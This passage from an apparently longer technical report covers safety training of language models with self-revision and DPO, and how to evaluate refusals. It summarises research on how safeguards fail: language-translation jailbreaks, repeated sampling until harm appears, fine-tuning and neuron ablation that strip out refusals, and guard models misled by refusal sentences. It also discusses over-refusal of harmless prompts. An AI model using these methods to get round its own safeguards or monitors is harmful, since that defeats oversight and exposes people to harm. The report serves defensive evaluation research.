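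Yuan and colleagues argue that judging the request makes a model brittle. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, for details of an electrical circuit to ignite fireworks material. It gave full calculations when the request was worded like an engineering problem but refused a version that mentioned lighting the material "at a distance", although both asked for the same information.

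OpenAI tested its own method by training two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and comparing them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses and about as safe on the rest. Its remaining mistakes were also less severe. It was more helpful too, but OpenAI measured helpfulness only on answers it had judged safe.

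Multiplying helpfulness by safety can also favor a slightly unsafe answer. If a more detailed answer about car theft scored 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, its reward would be 0.855, higher than the 0.8 for the fully safe answer. To choose among several rewrites in the loop, a developer would do better to discard any below a strict safety threshold, then keep the most helpful of the rest, than to use this score.

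*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method closer to this report's training loop, since the model rewrites its own answers. The model first rewrites a sensitive request to bring out a plausible harmless purpose, following written guidelines based partly on John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restricting someone. It then revises its original answer to meet that purpose. The model is fine-tuned on the original request paired with the revised answer, so it needs no rewriting step after training.

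Even before fine-tuning, the revised answers were usually more helpful. On 939 prompts from the Do-Not-Answer set, a judge model preferred Qwen3.5-27B's revised answer 70.1% of the time and its original 3.7% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 54.0% and 37.2%. Revision made Mistral-7B's answers worse, with shares of 22.9% and 55.2%, because the model largely failed to use the rewritten request. For every model, the judge rated the two answers no different in harmlessness in at least 96.9% of comparisons.

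Manoranjan and colleagues report that most of the gains in helpfulness remain after fine-tuning, with no loss of safety. However, their filter for training data checks only whether the revised answer is more helpful. In the loop, the original answer is harmful, so this filter could pass a revision that is more helpful to someone planning a crime, and the loop would still need its safety check.

### Refusals or partial answers

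Developers disagree about which kind of answer to train towards. The best argument for a plain refusal is that it is easy to check, because it clearly declines and contains no details that could turn out to be dangerous. The judges in the multilingual study agreed much more about refusals than about harm. Their disagreements about harm were mainly over partial compliance and information with both harmful and legitimate uses. Safe completions are answers of this kind, so they would probably raise the labeller's error rates and put more wrong pairs into each round.

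The case for partial answers is that a refusal fails every user with a good reason to ask, and most people who ask about keyless cars may have one. To decide whether to refuse, the model also has to guess the user's purpose, and o3's two replies about fireworks show how easily a change of wording can alter that guess. A partial answer depends less on the guess because everyone gets the same general information.

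One training set can contain both refusals that give specific reasons and partial answers. When a request states a harmful aim, a refusal with specific reasons gives up little useful help, and a judge can check it easily. Partial answers make more sense for topics with many legitimate users, if the labeller can tell an overview from working instructions. A developer can test this by having two people label a few hundred partial answers on each topic and comparing their labels with the labeller's. If the two people often disagree, the policy on that topic is too vague to train on. If they agree with each other but not with the labeller, the developer should keep plain refusals for that topic until the labeller improves.

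## Testing the trained model on unsafe prompts

A model can still be unsafe after its training run meets the stopping rule. As in the tests between rounds, the final test should use a judge other than the labeller. It also needs new prompts, and limits set in advance so that a bad result counts as a failure.

### A test that the loop can fail

The developer runs the same test on the model before the first round and after the last. The sizes below are examples.

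| Part of the test | What the developer runs | Result that counts against the loop |
|---|---|---|
| New unsafe prompts | 1,000 prompts from sources not used in training, one answer each | The share of harmful answers has not clearly fallen |
| Repeated attempts | 100 answers to each of 100 of those prompts | Many of the prompts still draw a harmful answer eventually |
| Second judge | A model unrelated to the labeller scores every answer | It finds much more harm than the labeller does |
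| Human reading | People read every answer the judge flags and 300 that it doesn't | They find harm in the unflagged answers |
| Harmless prompts | 500 that resemble unsafe prompts and 500 ordinary ones | Refusals exceed the agreed limit |
| General ability | Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation | Scores fall by more than the agreed amount |

People have to read some unflagged answers because the flagged ones reveal only the judge's false alarms, not its misses.

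Prompts from a new source can still overlap with the training data. The Manacá project checked 15,026 test items for runs of 13 words that also appeared in its training data. It found matches in 73 items, none of them in its safety or over-refusal tests. Such a search finds copies but misses rewordings, which is another reason to split generated prompts by seed, as Neuwinger and colleagues did.

The test also has to present prompts in the format the model was trained on. Before its safety training, the Manacá model went off topic when prompted in other models' chat formats. For example, it described a photograph when asked about photosynthesis. Off-topic answers like this are harmless, so a test in the wrong format could make an unsafe model look safe.

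### Refusal rate and harmful-answer rate

The refusal rate is the share of answers that decline the request, and the harmful-answer rate is the share that would help someone cause harm. They would add up to 100% if every answer to an unsafe prompt either refused or complied harmfully, but some answers do neither and some seem to do both:

| Answer to an unsafe prompt | Search for refusal phrases | Reader of the whole answer | Harmful? |
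|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises, then gives the instructions anyway | Refusal | Not a refusal | Yes |
| Explains why it won't help, without a stock phrase | Not a refusal | Refusal | No |
| Translates the request instead of answering it | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | No |
| Produces garbled text with words from the request | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | No |
| Apologises, then answers a harmless version of the question | Refusal | Not a refusal | No |

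Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that the choice of measure could reverse a result. They tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three open models. Translating the requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to a search for refusal phrases, but in only 4 according to a Qwen3 model that judged whether the answer gave specific, convincing help. They read Vicuna's 50 answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

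The last row of the table comes from Manoranjan and colleagues. Someone asked the model Phi-4 how to "terminate" people they don't like. It apologised and said it couldn't help, then explained how to dismiss an employee lawfully. A classifier that read the whole answer counted it as compliance, but such answers were safe.

For unsafe prompts, the harmful-answer rate is a better main result than the refusal rate, which helps to explain it. The developer should also report the share of unusable answers, because a model that produces only nonsense would have a harmful-answer rate of zero.

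### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 300 independent prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The true rate could therefore be about 1%. For other clean tests, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same limit.

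A rate of 1% may be acceptable for a single answer, but users can ask again. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A test of 300 prompts without a failure can't show that a model is unlikely to fail over repeated attempts. To show that the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is below 5%, the developer would need a failure rate below about 0.05% per answer, which takes around 5,840 independent answers without a failure to establish.

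As with sampling for training, the share of prompts that get a harmful answer over repeated attempts depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. If every prompt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, about 63% will get at least one within 100 attempts. If one prompt in a hundred always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do, the share stays at 1% regardless of the number of attempts. A test with one answer per prompt can't distinguish these two models, so the protocol repeats some prompts.

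Nguyen and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, without changing the wording. The randomness setting was the default of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In their main experiment, where the model answered each request once, none of their three evaluation methods had found a success. With 100 answers, the share of requests with at least one apparent success depended on who was judging:

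| Evaluation | Requests with a success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal human reading | About 42% |

Finding no failures with one answer per request is compatible with the 50% figure. If all the requests had the same failure rate, 50% within 100 attempts would mean about 0.7% per answer, and one answer to each of 50 requests would produce no failures about 70% of the time. The requests surely differ in their failure rates, so 0.7% is only an illustration. Llama 2-7B is a small, old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

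Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that mistakenly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, would flag at least one of 100 answers for 63% of prompts even if the model never failed. Some of the answers that Nguyen and colleagues inspected were incoherent text containing words from the request. A person should confirm that at least one of a prompt's flagged answers is unsafe before the prompt is counted as a failure. The developer can then report how the share of confirmed failures grows with the number of attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

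Confirmed results also need an error range. The final Manacá model had one real failure in 218 test prompts, a rate of 0.46%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2.6%.

### Refusals that continue into harm

The first row of the earlier table, an apology followed by the instructions, may sound like a rare accident. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found it in most of the answers they examined from one damaged model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing code, on 300 harmful examples. They then grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal:

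| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Began with a refusal, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even when the model was almost certain to open with a refusal, it went on to give harmful content for 69% of the requests. These shares don't apply to a model from the loop, because Tian and colleagues trained theirs to comply. But they show that a high probability of refusing at the first word is poor evidence of a safe answer.

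The loop could produce the same fault if it trains on rewrites that apologise and then comply. DPO scores each refusal as a whole, so a large improvement in the opening words could also hide a weak continuation.

While a model is being fine-tuned on untrusted data, Tian and colleagues' defence keeps its first-word probabilities close to the original model's and also trains it on every word of a fixed refusal. Across five models and three sets of harmful coding requests, the average attack success rate was 23% with the defence and 95% without it. Using both measures together worked better than either alone in all 15 pairings of model and test.

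Their scoring method suits the loop's final test. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 5. If an answer starts with a refusal and then turns harmful, the rating depends on the harmful part. Each answer gets three ratings, and a median of 3 or more counts as a successful attack. Unusable answers stay in the total as failed attacks. The researchers checked a random half of the answers by hand and agreed with every verdict on whether the attack had succeeded.

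Using a guard model to judge these answers is risky. Feng and colleagues found that a refusal sentence could make some guard models miss harm. In the worst combination of test set and sentence position, it changed WildGuard-7B's verdict on 59% of harmful answers. Asking the guard model for a separate refusal label doesn't solve this, because when a refusal sentence at the start made WildGuard-7B call a harmful answer harmless, it also made the model relabel the answer as a refusal in 62% of cases.

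Human readers can check whether an automated judge's mistakes affect the conclusion. In *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), a study of models that write by filling in gaps across the whole text, two people read complete answers and marked a refusal followed by harmful instructions as unsafe. On a set of jailbreak prompts, their labels showed slightly more harm than Llama Guard 3's, but both sets of labels showed that the defence under test had made the model safer.

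### Whether refusals survive later training

People often fine-tune a finished model again, for example to make it better at a particular job. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested how well different kinds of refusal survive this. They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The answers to the harmful prompts were stock refusals, a chat model's ordinary answers, or explanations of why the particular request was harmful.

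The table gives the share of answers to AdvBench requests that a judge rated harmful, before and after the extra training:

| Model | Stock refusals | Ordinary chat-model answers | Specific explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49%, then 75% | 47%, then 64% | 29%, then 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24%, then 87% | 18%, then 73% | 11%, then 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42%, then 80% | 38%, then 69% | 35%, then 61% |

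Models trained on specific explanations were the safest at both points, but part of their final advantage was already there at the first point. Between the two points, harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose by 30 percentage points when it had been trained on explanations and by 26 when it had been trained on stock refusals. Llama-3-8B was the only model with a clearly smaller rise after training on explanations, at 26 points compared with 38.

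Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite because it has little connection to the request. In one experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, reproducing either almost perfectly within roughly 100 training steps. The first updates were about eight times as large for a fixed refusal as for answers specific to each prompt. This fits their explanation, but the two kinds of answer also differed in length.

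DPO made some models very safe, but the effect didn't last through later training on harmless instructions. After DPO on existing preference pairs, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of the requests. After the later training, it did so for 75%. For Vicuna-7B, the share rose from 8% to 49%. When the pairs were chosen from each model's own answers, with safe and helpful ones preferred, the final shares were only slightly lower, at 71% for Mistral and 46% for Vicuna.

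The loop's refusals are specific to the request, which should help, but these results give little reason to expect them to last through much further training. Tian and colleagues protected their models with a fixed refusal, which seems to contradict the case against stock wording, but they kept training on it throughout the harmful fine-tuning. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a fixed refusal would last without that training.

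A developer can measure how well the model keeps refusing unsafe requests after further training by fine-tuning a copy of the finished model on 10,000 ordinary instructions and repeating the safety test. This check matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

### Refusals that depend on a few neurons

Someone who has a model's weights can also weaken its refusals without training it. In several open models, refusal depends heavily on a small set of neurons, and switching them off undoes much of the safety training while leaving most other abilities intact. Tests that use only prompts can't detect this weakness.

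*Addition by Subtraction* describes a way to spread refusal more widely through the model. The method finds the neurons that matter most for refusing and switches them off in stages while the model trains with DPO, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. It switches them back on at the end. The training data contained 1,000 safety pairs, 850 general examples and 150 harmless prompts from XSTest.

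The researchers then attacked the models by searching again for important neurons and switching them off. They scored the answers from 0 for no harmful help to 1 for detailed harmful help, and took the highest score for each prompt across five stages of the attack. The defence lowered the average of these scores from 0.81 to 0.11 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.74 to 0.33 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

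The same training helped against disguised requests, although the training data contained none. The average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 48% to 18% across ten ways of rewording harmful prompts.

The over-refusal result is less convincing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts fell from 5% to 1%, but the 100 test prompts came from the same collection as the 150 training prompts. The model may have learned XSTest's style, which the protocol's rule about new sources is meant to prevent.

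The basic loop doesn't encourage refusal to spread across more neurons, so a developer who releases the weights should include tests that interfere with the model's internal activity. These tests are less urgent if users can reach the model only through a service the developer controls.

### Critique, revision and DPO on Llama 3-8B

In a small study, *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the two stages of Constitutional AI on one model, Llama 3-8B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The study reported results on both safety and general ability. Zhang first taught the base model to follow instructions, using a public set of GPT-4 answers. The model then criticised and revised its own answers to harmful questions collected by Anthropic. Zhang used 10,000 of the 11,000 resulting conversations for supervised training on the revisions.

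In the second stage, GPT-4o picked the less harmful of two new answers to each question. It could not choose in about 3% of cases, which Zhang dropped. About 5,000 pairs went into DPO. The table compares the final model with the one that had learned only to follow instructions:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench score, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
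| MT-Bench score, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench score, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The model became safer but still gave harmful answers to two in five requests. Nearly all the loss in dialogue quality came in the second turn, where the model has to build on its first answer. Zhang suggests the model may have become less helpful because it declined some questions. But MT-Bench consists mostly of ordinary tasks, so refusals probably don't explain a drop of a full point.

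Another possible cause is that some outputs became repetitive. In one case, the model kept thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang traced this to revisions with repeated emojis, which the model had learned to imitate in the supervised stage. The loop's harm check would pass such a revision, because repeated emojis don't make a polite refusal unsafe. The developer therefore needs a separate filter for repetition before training, and should count repetitive answers in the final test.

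Zhang concludes that small models may struggle to improve themselves and that this ability may emerge only in larger models. The study trained no larger model and didn't test whether removing the emojis would have prevented the collapse, so the bad training data is enough to explain it.

The recipe also differs from the loop at several points:

| Step | Zhang's recipe | The loop |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of answers to revise | Every answer | Only answers that the labeller flags |
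| Use of the revision | Target for supervised training | Preferred answer in a DPO pair |
| Rejected answer | The worse of two new samples | The original harmful answer |
| Number of rounds | One | One or more |

The result is therefore some evidence that a small model can learn from its own revisions, but it does not show how much the loop contributed. Zhang reports no safety result for the model between the two stages, so the 29-point fall could have come mainly from either one. Zhang also did not test the model on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

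### Comparisons that would isolate the loop's effect

Even a large improvement in the final test would leave open which parts of the loop had caused it. Each comparison below changes one part and keeps the prompts, the starting model and the test the same:

| Version to train | What to keep fixed | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses on a plain instruction, without feedback | The harmful answers and DPO | The value of self-feedback |
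| A stock refusal replaces each self-written one | The harmful answers and DPO | The value of refusals specific to the request |
| Supervised training on the refusals alone | The refusals | The value of the rejected answers |
| One round instead of several | The total number of pairs and updates | The value of sampling from the updated model |

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) offers a partial template for the training data in the first comparison. It used a fixed instruction to obtain refusals and trained on them with DPO. But the refusals came from the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, and the harmful answers came from a third model with weak safety training. Copying that set-up would change which model wrote the answers as well as remove the feedback, so the model being trained has to write both versions of the refusal.

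Gallego's refined-DPO experiment is the closest to the third comparison. Training on pairs did much better than training on revisions alone, but another model had written the answers. A new test should tune the learning rate and number of epochs separately for the supervised version. Otherwise, DPO could look better only because the supervised version was trained with poor settings.

In the running example, the second round requires 10,000 new answers and adds 270 correct pairs. A control for the extra round could add the same number of pairs to a single round with only 1,000 more prompts, at the first round's harm rate (1,000 × 30% × 90%). If the single round with those extra prompts does as well as two rounds, the second round's benefit came from having more data. If two rounds do better, that supports training on the faults that remain after the first update. The comparison is fair only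 if both versions have equally accurate labels, so people should remove the false flags first.

Small differences can come from chance, so each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. A developer comparing two trained models should look at the individual prompts as well as the totals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that the final Manacá model and another Portuguese model, Tucano2-qwen, each refused 17 of 184 harmless prompts, but they didn't refuse any of the same ones.

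The project compared models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models differ. Suppose only the full loop fails on 14 unsafe prompts, and only the version without feedback fails on 30. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Prompts on which both fail don't affect this calculation, but people should still read those answers because they show harm that feedback didn't remove.
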